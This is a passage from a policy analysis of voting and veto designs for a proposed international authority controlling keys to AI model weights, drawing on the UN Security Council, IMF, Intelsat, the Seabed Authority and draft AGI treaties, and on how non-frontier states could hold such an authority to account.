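The Assembly debated the Russian and Chinese veto on Iran five days after the sanctions monitors' mandate was due to expire. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) dates the veto to 17 September 2026 and the mandate's expiry to 26 September. The Assembly met on 1 October. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that China blamed the United States for leaving the 2015 nuclear deal and attacking Iran during negotiations, while the European Union's delegate said the monitors were still needed. The Assembly's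 president admitted that such debates cannot substitute for effective action by the Council. If a key authority copied this procedure, a hospital could lose its model and wait two weeks for an explanation.

### A council of two

The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would at first let only the United States and China choose the director. The institute, an American organisation, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The treaty would control training runs and chips, not keys to model weights. But its Article III sets out in unusual detail who would decide and how, so the founders of an authority over keys might well start from it.

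The two governments' Executive Council would also set policy, adopt the budget and approve inspections. It would act by consensus, so either government could block a proposal. A technical body under the director would do the daily work, and either government could veto its decisions. The Council could invite other parties to selected debates, where they could speak but not vote.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, instead gave the Security Council's permanent members seats on a larger council, but no veto.

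| | Earlier version | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Five permanent and ten elected members | The United States and China, with others possible later |
| Ordinary decisions | Majority | Consensus |
| Appointing or recalling the director | Two-thirds | Consensus |
| Assembly of all parties | Yes, with one vote each | None |
| Who pays the regular budget | All parties | Council members |
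| Medium-sized training runs | Approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |

Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for the later design. No AI agreement would work without both the United States and China, and each wants to verify the other's compliance for itself. The rules can also be changed faster when fewer states have to agree. They leave open which other states would join the Council, which they expect to depend on bargaining power. Their draft centralises only a few functions, so that the two governments give up as little autonomy as possible.

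The speed comes mainly from the director's emergency powers. If waiting would create a security risk, the director could immediately change the limits on training, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

If the director learned of a new method that made the existing training limit unsafe and cut the limit to a tenth, the old limit would return on day 31 unless both governments agreed to the cut. A government whose laboratories wanted to use the method would have a strong reason to object. It might be able to block the cut sooner, because the draft does not make clear whether the general veto over the technical body applies during the first 30 days.

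Requiring consensus could also leave the body without a director or a budget. Article III provides no acting director if the two governments cannot agree on an appointment, and no temporary budget if they cannot agree on spending. Since removing a director would also need consensus, either government could keep a director who favoured it in office until the term ended.

### How it looks from India

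Suppose an Indian institute wanted to train a medical model using 5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ and requires approval for those above 10²². India would have to report the run in advance, hand over the code and give the technical body's staff supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. Either could refuse, and the draft does not require a reason. The technical body could make an exception for medical work, but either government could veto that too.

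The United States and China would need each other's approval for their own runs of this size. If Washington blocked a Chinese run out of spite, Beijing could block an American one the next week. India could not retaliate, because neither power would need approval from Indian inspectors. The vetoes would protect the two powers from each other but leave India exposed to either one, or to a deal between them.

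India would have few other ways to apply pressure. It would not pay into the regular budget, so it could not threaten to withhold money. It could speak in the Council only if both members invited it. If it left the agreement, the remaining parties would deny it the chips it needed. The draft includes a dispute procedure, but India would still have no vote on the rules.

Rost uses a test from political theory called non-domination, under which the people affected by a decision must be able in practice to challenge, review and override it. India could perhaps obtain a review, but it could not override a decision. The draft therefore does badly on this test, even if both governments act in good faith.

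The best reply is that India might be worse off without the agreement. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, and that only the United States and China together have the influence to stop it. A government that shared this belief might accept a small council in exchange for protection, but one that thought the danger exaggerated would see two competitors deciding what it could build. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join but mention economic sanctions as a possible incentive, so joining alone would not prove that a government thought the arrangement fair.

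### Could the veto be made less damaging?

The UN Charter already limits the veto by subject, with disappointing results. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, but they have sometimes vetoed a ruling that a question was procedural and then vetoed the proposal itself. The UK government calls this the "double veto".

The Charter also requires members to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes to which they are parties. Security Council Report found eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and cites a scholar who counted 16 violations between 1952 and 1990. Compliance has been extremely rare since 1960, partly because there is no agreed definition of a "dispute" or a "party". A key authority should list the decisions open to veto in its treaty and let an independent panel settle doubtful cases. Recusal would be easier to enforce than at the UN, because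 a release application names the developer, and the treaty could automatically remove the veto of the developer's home state over sanctions against it.

Voluntary promises are weaker still. France and Mexico have persuaded 107 states to support a pledge against vetoes in cases of mass atrocity, and 130 states back a similar code of conduct. Among the permanent members, only France supports the pledge, and only France and Britain support the code. China, Russia and the United States, which still cast vetoes, support neither.

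*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes narrow vetoes for a different purpose. Institutions could block the transfer or deployment of AI research that met conditions set in advance, such as a credible risk of military use, and their decisions could be appealed. The communities most exposed to the harm would also hold vetoes. This would give non-frontier states real power over releases, though Sahoo and colleagues admit that hostile actors could capture a veto. It would not help a state whose own application someone else had blocked.

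Frontier states might accept a duty to give reasons for a veto, since it would demand little of them. In 2012 five small countries proposed that permanent members explain their vetoes in writing, but withdrew the proposal after the permanent members opposed it. Reasons would be more useful before the vote than in a debate two weeks later. A key authority could disregard any veto without a written explanation, and let cleared reviewers see the parts too dangerous to publish. The explanation might still be a pretext, but a government that invented a biological risk would have to describe it to people able to check.

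Requiring two objectors would have made a much bigger difference at the UN. The 323 vetoes fell on 267 proposals, so at most 56 proposals drew more than one. A single state therefore blocked at least 211 of them, or 79 percent. That figure overstates the likely effect, since permanent members would have tried harder to find partners if they had needed them. China, for example, has often abstained when Russia was casting a veto anyway.

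The rule would not always produce better decisions either. Russia and China both opposed the draft on Iran, so it would still have failed. The American draft on Western Sahara would have passed, and the Council would have endorsed Moroccan sovereignty without the referendum it had promised the Sahrawis.

If blocking a decision took two objectors, neither government in a council of two could stop the other, so the council would need more members. Frontier states would then argue about who those members should be. The United States would probably find a second objector among its allies more easily than China would. The Soviet Union had an ally on the Security Council in 1946, Poland, but Poland held only a temporary seat.

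The last remedy is to let a wider vote override a veto. Under a 1950 procedure called Uniting for Peace, the General Assembly can take up a matter when the Security Council deadlocks. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed action over their attack on Egypt. The Council then sent the matter to the Assembly by seven votes to two, in a procedural vote that neither country could veto. The Assembly created a peacekeeping force and the two countries withdrew, though probably more because of American financial pressure. The Assembly can recommend measures but cannot order states to carry them out.

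The UN General Assembly has done better with tasks that did not require the vetoing state's help. In 2016, after repeated Russian vetoes, it set up a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria. A key authority could similarly allow two-thirds of all its members to extend an existing licence for a few months despite a veto. The key would have to be divided so that those members could use it without the objecting state's share. Overriding a veto on a first release would be much riskier, because the objector might be right.

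The founders would need to agree on this before the treaty took effect. Changing the UN Charter's veto requires ratification by all five permanent members, and a key authority's veto holders would be just as reluctant to weaken their powers later.

An overruled state can also refuse to cooperate. Trygve Lie, the first UN Secretary-General, wrote that the Soviet Union vetoed his reappointment in October 1950. The General Assembly then extended his term by three years without the Security Council's recommendation. The Soviet government refused to deal with him, and he announced his resignation in 1952.

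## Would weighted voting be more credible than a veto?

Weighted voting would be more credible than a veto only if no state had enough votes to block a decision alone. At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, the United States has 16.49 percent of the votes and the most important decisions need 85 percent, so it can block them alone. Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, adopted rules in the 1970s that let the other members overrule the largest one if nearly all of them agreed. A detailed plan for weighted votes over AI, published in January 2026, would give the United States 52 percent of the equity and, on one reading, more than two-thirds of the votes.

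### What should a state's votes depend on?

Governments usually weight votes when an organisation handles money. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, finds weighted votes mainly in development banks and commodity organisations. The banks weight votes by contributions, and the commodity organisations weight them by imports and exports. An authority over AI model keys could weight votes by any of several measures, and each would favour different states.

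| Votes based on | Existing example | Who would gain | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money paid in | World Bank | Rich states | Wealth buys control |
| Size of economy | IMF | United States and China | Votes lag behind growth |
| Use | Intelsat | States with many users | States can inflate their figures |
| Population | Council of the EU, in part | India and China | The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people |
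| Computing power | None | United States and China | States earn votes by building what the authority is meant to control |
| Exposure to risk | None | Non-frontier states, by their own account | Nobody knows how to measure it |

Weighting votes by exposure to risk has the best moral case, because it would give votes to the people a bad release could hurt. But a state with poor computer security and weak hospitals is more exposed than one that has invested in both, so it would get more votes for having neglected them.

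Governments can still disagree about voting weights when a formula combines several measures. Most of an IMF member's votes depend on its quota, which is its financial contribution. The IMF's quota formula gives half its weight to the size of a country's economy, 30 percent to its openness to trade and finance, 15 percent to how much its foreign receipts vary and 5 percent to its reserves. It then shrinks the differences between countries slightly. Governments negotiated these numbers and no longer agree on them. The IMF's Diriyah Guiding Principles, which its members endorsed in April 2026, record differing views on whether the 2008 formula is still sound and an agreement to work on a new one. India has about 18 percent of the world's population but 2.75 percent of IMF quotas.

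Basic votes, which every member receives in equal number, can give small states some protection. At the IMF, they make up about 5 percent of all votes. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, reports that Ethiopia has 0.06 percent of the quotas and 0.09 percent of the votes. Basic votes raise its share by half, but Ethiopia still has almost no influence alone. It shares a seat on the IMF's board with 16 other African countries, and the 17 together have 1.40 percent of the votes, while the United States has nearly 12 times as many.

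### The hidden veto at the IMF

The United States can veto amendments to the IMF's charter and changes to quotas because these need 85 percent of the votes, and all the other members together have 83.51 percent. No other member can block these decisions alone.

A high threshold also has a disadvantage for the state that benefits from it. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites research by Leech showing that American power at the IMF is much greater than the US share of the votes, but falls steeply as the required majority rises. At 85 percent, many other groups can also block proposals, so the United States has more trouble passing its own. A frontier state that demanded a very high threshold for releases would likewise make it harder to release its own models.

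The IMF's latest quota increase shows how long a single member can hold up a decision it has not opposed. In December 2023, governors with 92.86 percent of the votes approved a 50 percent rise in every member's quota (IMF, 2023). The increase takes effect only when members with 85 percent of quotas have consented in writing. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) lists 132 members, including China and Russia, that had consented by 29 October 2025. Together, the 132 held 72.78 percent of quotas. The United States, with 17.42 percent, had not consented. Even if every other member had, the total would have been about 82.6 percent, below the required 85 percent.

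The IMF's board moved the deadline from November 2025 to May 2026, and then to 15 November 2026. The Bretton Woods Project (2026), which monitors the IMF and World Bank, noted in April that the United States had not yet ratified the increase. That month the G-24 (2026), a group of developing countries, called for timely completion of the increase. In October the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the IMF had sufficient resources, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

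Every IMF quota would rise by the same percentage, so the United States would keep its veto, and the Trump administration had asked Congress to approve the increase in its budget request for 2026. A power struggle is therefore too simple an explanation for the delay. *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, by Ranck and Smith, describes a dispute in Washington over how to count the cost. The 2010 reforms, it adds, took effect only in 2016, after Congress and the administration at the time had struggled for five years to agree. In a key authority, a state with a blocking share could stall a decision in the same way without ever deciding to oppose it. The treaty could reduce this danger by letting each government's representative give final consent to routine changes, without a new vote at home.

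Voting shares also fall out of date. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024. Its IMF quota is 6.40 percent, and no other member has a larger gap between its economy and its votes. The United States is underrepresented too, but it has chosen to let its share fall to make room for new members and reduce its financial commitment, while protecting its veto.

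The IMF's ministerial committee has endorsed the principle that representative governance is fundamental to the Fund's "credibility and legitimacy" (IMF, 2026). A practical reason to give China more votes, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that developing countries may avoid institutions they think the West dominates. The Service also gives a reason for American reluctance, which is that Chinese officials reportedly blocked a World Bank report that recommended reforming China's state-owned companies and pressed the Bank to improve China's rating in another publication.

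China's dissatisfaction was one reason it founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4 percent of the votes. The bank's most important decisions need three-quarters of the votes, so China has the same kind of hidden veto there. A frontier state could similarly start a rival to the authority over model keys if its votes fell far behind its capabilities, and it would have its own models to place under the new authority.

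Automatic adjustment would keep votes up to date, but if key shares matched votes, every adjustment would also require replacing the shares. Replacing them every five years might be manageable, although a new frontier state could emerge in that time.

### How Intelsat's largest member lost its veto

Intelsat was founded to own and run a global network of communications satellites. Under its interim agreement of 1964, members' votes depended on their use of the network, which they first estimated from international telephone traffic. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the estimate also included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which favoured the United States because of its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The US share started at 60.1 percent and could not fall below 50.5 percent, because new members could take no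 more than 17 percent between them.

The United States could therefore block any decision, but to pass 14 important kinds of decision it needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 percent between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If a disagreement over satellites, the budget, contracts or launches lasted 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent, and the United States could go ahead with the support of those three countries alone.

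A threshold that falls with time is useful for ending a deadlock, and a key authority could copy it for licence renewals. But it favours the side that can wait longer. The United States could put off a satellite contract for 60 days more easily than a hospital could go that long without a model.

According to Forethought, the United States conceded long-term influence in exchange for speed. It wanted a quick success in the space race and a strong say over early choices, especially the type of satellite, so it promised to renegotiate later, when everyone expected its technological lead to have shrunk. Negotiations on the permanent rules began in 1969, the year the network achieved global coverage.

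The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization “INTELSAT”* (1971) took effect in February 1973. Votes on its Board of Governors were still weighted by use, but no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the total. The Board distributed any excess equally among the other governors, which helped the smallest users most. If one member accounted for half the use on a Board of 20, each of the other 19 governors would gain about half a percentage point.

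The Board tried to reach unanimity. If it failed, a substantive decision could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of how many votes they held. A member with 40 percent of the votes could prevent the others from reaching two-thirds, but they could still pass the decision under the second rule. On a Board of 20, any 17 governors could overrule the United States and two allies. The United States therefore needed three allies to block a decision, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can block one alone.

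States with little traffic had other ways to take part. Groups of at least five small users from the same region could have a governor regardless of their share, up to five such governors in all. Each member state had one vote in an Assembly, which normally met every two years, considered complaints and voted on treaty amendments. Most practical decisions stayed with the Board, where heavier users still had more influence.

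The authority could build both of the Board's routes into a key by splitting it twice, once by votes with a threshold of two-thirds, and once into 20 equal shares with a threshold of 17. Requiring at least four governors on the first route would take an extra lock. A frontier state might accept this for renewals, since at worst a model it disliked would keep running. It would be much less likely to let 17 other governments release a model built by its own companies.

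The comparison with satellites has another weakness, which Forethought acknowledges. The United States gave up control as its lead shrank. If advanced AI widened its lead instead, the United States would have less reason to keep a promise to renegotiate. But its allies have more to bargain with than in 1964, because American AI companies depend on Taiwanese chips and Dutch chip-making machines.

### Several majorities at once

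The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, protects powerful minorities without weighted votes. Each of the 36 states on its Council has one vote, but separate groups of these states, called chambers, can block some decisions by a vote among their own members.

A 1994 agreement sets out the groups. Four seats go to major consumers or importers of the metals found on the seabed, four to the largest investors in seabed mining, and four to major exporters of the same metals. Each of these three groups forms a chamber. Six more seats go to developing states with special interests, such as landlocked states and those with large populations, and the other 18 are distributed to balance the regions. The developing states in these last 24 seats form the fourth chamber.

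When the Council cannot reach consensus, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of the members voting, and it fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. This form of double majority gives each interest a veto without giving one to any single state. For example, three of the four importers can block a measure that the other 33 members support.

The exact wording of a key authority's voting rule would be very important. Suppose the United States and China formed a chamber of two. If a decision failed when a majority of the chamber opposed it, both would have to object to block it, because one out of two is not a majority. If a decision needed majority support, either could block it alone.

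The Seabed Authority also has an unusual rule that favours approval of mining plans. Once its expert commission has recommended a plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council does nothing within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan is approved. This protects applicants from political obstruction. In a key authority, the same rule would suit licence renewals for well-understood models, but applying it to first releases would give the experts nearly all the power.

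Chambers have not been enough to bring the United States into the Authority, even though the 1994 agreement reserved a seat among the importers for the world's largest economy. The US government signed that agreement, but the Senate has never approved the underlying treaty. Forethought suggests that the lack of weighted voting kept the United States out, but the country also believed it could act alone. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under American law, without waiting for the Authority.

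### "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill adapts Intelsat's interim bargain to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He proposes an organisation with a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Its role would be broader than a key authority's, but it would also encrypt its model weights and divide the means of decrypting them among governments. MacAskill says the details are "almost certainly off-base" and offers them for others to improve.

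The nine founders would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are important to the supply of chips (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea). Other states could join later by buying equity.

| Holder | Equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
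| States in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Yes for states, no for companies or individuals |

A state would be in good standing if it stayed out of frontier training and did not attack members. These states would divide their 10 percent, half of it equally and half by population. If every non-founder qualified, India would receive about 1 percent, although it has four times as many people as the United States. This share might not carry a vote, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

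Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. MacAskill's main text requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders for major decisions, including when to deploy a model or release its weights.

The treaty draft in the appendix leaves out the founders' agreement and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. It also does not specify what happens to the votes attached to company-owned equity. If those votes disappear, the American share depends on who buys the 23 percent for sale. The figures below assume that states in good standing can vote.

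| Who owns the 23 percent | Equity with votes | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| States own all of it | 100% | 52.0% |
| States and companies own half each | 88.5% | 58.8% |
| Companies own all of it | 77% | 67.5% |
| Nobody has bought any yet | 77% | 67.5% |

In the last two cases, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, enough for a two-thirds majority without any other country. Because the equity would go on sale in stages, the United States might start with this majority. It would keep it until other states had bought more than one percentage point of the equity. If states in good standing could not vote, the American share would be 52 of 67, or 77.6 percent, until other states bought in.

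The treaty could instead require two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting equity. The United States would then always need another 14.7 percentage points from other states. The difference matters because the appendix counts treaty amendments as major decisions. On the reading most favourable to the United States, it could amend the treaty alone. Under the main text it would still need the support of five other founders, a requirement the appendix omits.

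The keys would follow yet another rule. Each founder would hold part of what is needed to decrypt the weights, and any six of the nine founders (two-thirds) could together decrypt them, whatever their equity.

Six founders could therefore decrypt the weights without the United States. If the eight smaller founders held equal equity, those six would have about 11 percent. The United States could veto a release with its 52 percent, but the key would not stop the six from releasing the weights anyway, and half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States.

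The key would also give the allies a check that the votes might not. Any four founders could keep the weights locked by refusing to take part, even if the United States had two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill wants to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI, and a six-of-nine key would help as long as no readable copy existed elsewhere. Requiring a separate American key as well would prevent the other founders from decrypting the weights without the United States, which still could not decrypt them alone.

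The plan also gives the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres. It does not specify whether one leader could use them alone. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* is another version of the same text. In a note to it, MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse, and mentions an alternative in which each founding country could destroy only its own chips.

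MacAskill defends the American majority by arguing that the likely alternative is American control with no partners. A small group could agree quickly, and the other members could at least constrain the largest. The United States would get skilled people, a secure supply of chips and help with costs. MacAskill admits that the choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. China could join later, but MacAskill assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder.

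The weak point in this argument is the size of the American share. With 34 percent, the United States could still block any decision that needs two-thirds of the votes, including a release it considered dangerous, leaving another 18 percent for other states. That extra 18 percent lets it decide everything else alone. The United States has accepted less before, at Intelsat in 1973 and at the IMF. MacAskill could reply that it might never join on such terms while it leads the field, and that Intelsat's members first had to accept an American majority.

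The treaty would be temporary, as Intelsat's first agreement was. Permanent arrangements would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This is a weak promise to non-founders, because the organisation would make its most important decisions before the renegotiation, and by then the United States might have little need for anyone's consent. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the project since first writing the plan, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

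### What governments and the public accept

The practice of existing organisations gives some support to the veto. In a study by Blake and Payton of about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, summarised by Forethought, small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity. The study found no significant difference based on how democratic the founding governments were. About 45 percent of organisations in the period after the Second World War used majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted voting.

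A key authority would be a security organisation, so its founders would probably lean towards unanimity too. But these figures cover only the founding rules governments agreed to, not whether outvoted members later obeyed or whether the public thought the rules fair. An outvoted member of an ordinary organisation can refuse to cooperate, whereas a state that lost a vote on a key might find its models locked. Founders of a key authority would therefore have more reason to want a veto than most of the governments in the study had.

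The best evidence for weighted voting comes from lending. Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with about 3 and 1 percent of the votes. But they were risking only money, and a bad loan does a member far less harm than a leaked model might. Developing countries have been less willing to accept weighted voting and campaigned against it in the 1960s and 1970s, although some still supported it in development banks and commodity agreements.

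A 1980 legal study by Zamora, also in Forethought's overview, found that organisations with weighted votes were the most efficient and reached the most consensus. Zamora attributed this to their narrow tasks, objective criteria and very competent staff. An authority over model keys might meet these conditions when renewing licences for models that had already passed agreed tests, but it would not when its members disagreed about what a new model could do.

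People who work at international organisations seem to care about more than votes. In a survey that Forethought reports, they considered organisations more legitimate when membership was regional, non-state groups had access and diplomats deliberated before deciding. They also thought that consensus rules made organisations worse at solving problems. As insiders, they may judge slow procedures more harshly than people harmed by fast ones would.

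Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) ran survey experiments in four countries, giving people chosen at random different descriptions of an international organisation. Both procedures and results affected how legitimate people thought the organisation was, and a wider range of qualities mattered for economic organisations than for security ones. This suggests that a fair voting rule would not make up for a disastrous release, and that the public might pay less attention to the details of a key authority's procedures than to those of a bank.

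Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2019) also used survey experiments to study whether shifting authority to the international level affects its perceived legitimacy. Such experiments measure first impressions of a description, and people may feel differently about a voting rule after they have lost something because of it. For a more direct test of a key authority, researchers could tell people in India and the United States that the authority had refused a model their hospitals wanted. Some would learn that one state had vetoed the model, others that it had fallen short in a weighted vote, and others that a majority of one chamber had opposed it. Researchers would then ask whether their government should obey, to see which refusal people were most willing to accept.

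## How would it answer to states that build no frontier models, and to the public?

An authority over AI model keys could answer to states that build no frontier models by giving them votes, information or guaranteed access to models. Access would probably be worth more to most of them than a vote, since each would have a very small share of the votes and few could test a frontier model themselves. The United Nations has offered every government a forum on AI since July 2026, but the forum has no power over any model. The public has even less influence, and the most ambitious plan to give it some is a global assembly of citizens chosen by lottery.

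### Why non-frontier states have a claim

A dangerous release could harm people in any country, including those whose governments had no part in approving it. Non-frontier states that joined would also have to promise not to build powerful models outside the authority's control. Tuvalu would lose nothing by making that promise, but India or South Korea might have to abandon a national programme.

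Many of these states would also depend on models that the authority could switch off. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) illustrates the risk of such dependence with the June 2026 attacks on large data centres in the Gulf, which disrupted banking, payments, transport and logistics in neighbouring states that had no role in the conflict. An expired licence for a widely used model could have similar effects.

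*Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) mentions fairness as a reason to include more states, but suggests the strongest argument is practical. Rules on AI have to be global to work, because bad actors can move or hide their location. If one government let a company run stolen weights in its data centres, the authority's locks would protect nobody. Frontier states therefore need the other states' cooperation, and can expect to give something in return.

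### Should power follow capability?

The opposing view is that frontier states should make the decisions because only they have models to surrender. A state with no models could vote to lock other countries' models without giving up anything itself, or vote to release them because it wanted a copy. Frontier states can also leave, and an authority without them would have almost nothing to control.

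This is a good argument for protecting a frontier state when the authority decides about that state's models, but not for giving the state extra votes on an Indian training run or a Kenyan hospital's licence.

The case for giving frontier states extra votes is also partly circular. If the authority restricted training elsewhere, it would help keep today's frontier states ahead, and their lead would then justify their extra votes. A treaty could reduce this problem by tying extra votes to models a state had actually placed under lock, and by letting those votes expire.

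### Where these states stand now

The usual evidence of exclusion is that 118 of the 193 UN members belong to none of the main international initiatives on AI. The figure comes from the September 2024 final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which examined seven initiatives from outside the UN. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) repeats the figure and reports that only seven members had joined all the initiatives. The seven initiatives included statements by the G7 and the G20, which most states cannot join, so the count partly reflects whom the founders invited.

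Stauffacher was still citing the 118 figure as current in July 2026. The World Internet Conference also cites a 2025 index, in which six of 40 countries had signed all five main declarations on AI safety. The index is newer, but it covers a different list of agreements and leaves out most of the world, so it cannot show whether the 118 figure has fallen.

The bigger change since 2024 has been at the UN, where every member can now take part in two new bodies. One of them, the scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed over American opposition, published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its main warning, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), is that by the time the evidence about a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel gives an assessment to governments that have no AI scientists to produce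 their own, but it does not approve or reject models.

If a key authority relied on the panel's advice, it would also depend on the panel's reputation. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such scientific bodies lose their authority if they fail to balance political legitimacy against scientific credibility.

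The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups attended the two-day meeting, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). New co-chairs are preparing a second session, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges them to build it around the panel's findings. The Dialogue has given the 118 countries a real improvement in their opportunity to speak, but it has not changed who makes the decisions.

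Britain is trying a smaller group. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that the prime minister was presenting the country as an honest broker. On 30 November 2026 he proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

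- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Of the four guardrails, those on disclosure and independent checks would most help states that build no frontier models. None of the four gives these states a vote or promises them access. Britain is also offering other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. That could be very useful to a government with no testers of its own, although a later British government could withdraw the offer.

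Most states that build no frontier models have no seat of their own in the G20, though the African Union has represented its 55 members there since 2023. Even full membership does not guarantee an invitation to G20 summits. In November 2025 President Trump said that South Africa, a founding member, would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Miami.

### What Global South groups want

Two coalitions of civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued joint demands during the Geneva meeting. They object to what they call "AI extractivism", in which poorer countries supply labour, minerals and energy to the AI industry but get little influence or profit. CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance* reports that they want public investment in computing power, fairer rules on data, and accountability along the whole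 supply chain. They also want to adopt the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from climate agreements, under which every state has duties but those that are richest and bear the most responsibility have more.

In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) of AI Safety Asia, a non-governmental organisation, call for the Dialogue to set up workstreams with regionally balanced leaders, regular progress reports and a formal way for outsiders to submit evidence. One workstream would cover catastrophic risks and could commission its own technical assessments. They concede that policymakers in Asia and the Pacific have barely begun to discuss such risks because they are busy keeping up with foreign AI products. An authority over model keys would therefore ask many governments to vote on dangers they have had little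 chance to study.

The World Internet Conference's framework, posted as a preprint in November 2026, comes closest to describing how an authority might answer to states that build no frontier models. It proposes hearings where governments would review how major decisions are made, to catch unfair procedures before they damage trust. Developers of leading models would have to assess and manage the risks, and affected parties would have a right to supervise them. A platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly would coordinate these arrangements and might later gain enforcement powers.

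The framework's origins matter, since the conference behind it is based in Beijing and its contributors include Alibaba and Tencent. The framework criticises export controls on AI technology, which would suit China as well as poorer countries. But a Cambridge researcher co-led the work, and contributors also came from Brazil and Sri Lanka. Hearings would be a good idea whoever proposed them, and China's commitment to them would become clear when another state asked for one about a Chinese model.

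### What each instrument would let a state do

An elected seat on the council would let a state read the documents, propose decisions and vote, but most states would rarely hold one. If the authority had 178 members and copied the IAEA's Board, which has 22 elected seats with two-year terms, about 165 states would compete for those seats, and each would serve an average of two years in every 15.

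A temporary seat also attracts attempts to buy its holder's vote. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rises by 59 percent on average while it serves on the UN Security Council. The aid helps the country's government, but people who would suffer from a bad release might prefer a vote that could not be bought.

A shared approver seat would be permanent. Aarne and Petrie, who suggest one for the smaller states in their plan for AI chips, leave open how those states would decide when to sign. Suppose 30 of them split the seat's signing key into 30 shares:

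| Shares needed to sign | States able to stop the seat from signing |
|---|---|
| 20 of 30 | 11 |
| 16 of 30 | 15 |
| 11 of 30 | 20 |

If every approver has to sign, a seat that doesn't sign blocks the decision. At a threshold of 20, a frontier state could block a decision without using its own veto by winning over only 11 small states. At a threshold of 11, it could get the seat's signature with the support of 11 friendly states, even if the other 19 objected. Sixteen is probably the safest threshold, because neither side could win without about half the group.

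Thirty states sharing the seat could keep a dangerous model locked, but they could not release a useful one without every other approver's signature. Their best hope of gaining access would be to offer their consent in exchange. They would also have to agree among themselves, which might be difficult for a bloc that included both India and Pakistan.

A right to information and reasons would let a state learn about an application before the decision, submit evidence, and receive an explanation afterwards. Of the possible instruments, this one demands the least of frontier states, so they are most likely to offer it. Its value depends on whether a state has staff with the expertise to use it. Bąk and colleagues point out that many countries have no regulator able to evaluate a frontier model, and Stauffacher wants donors to pay for developing countries to keep experts in Geneva.

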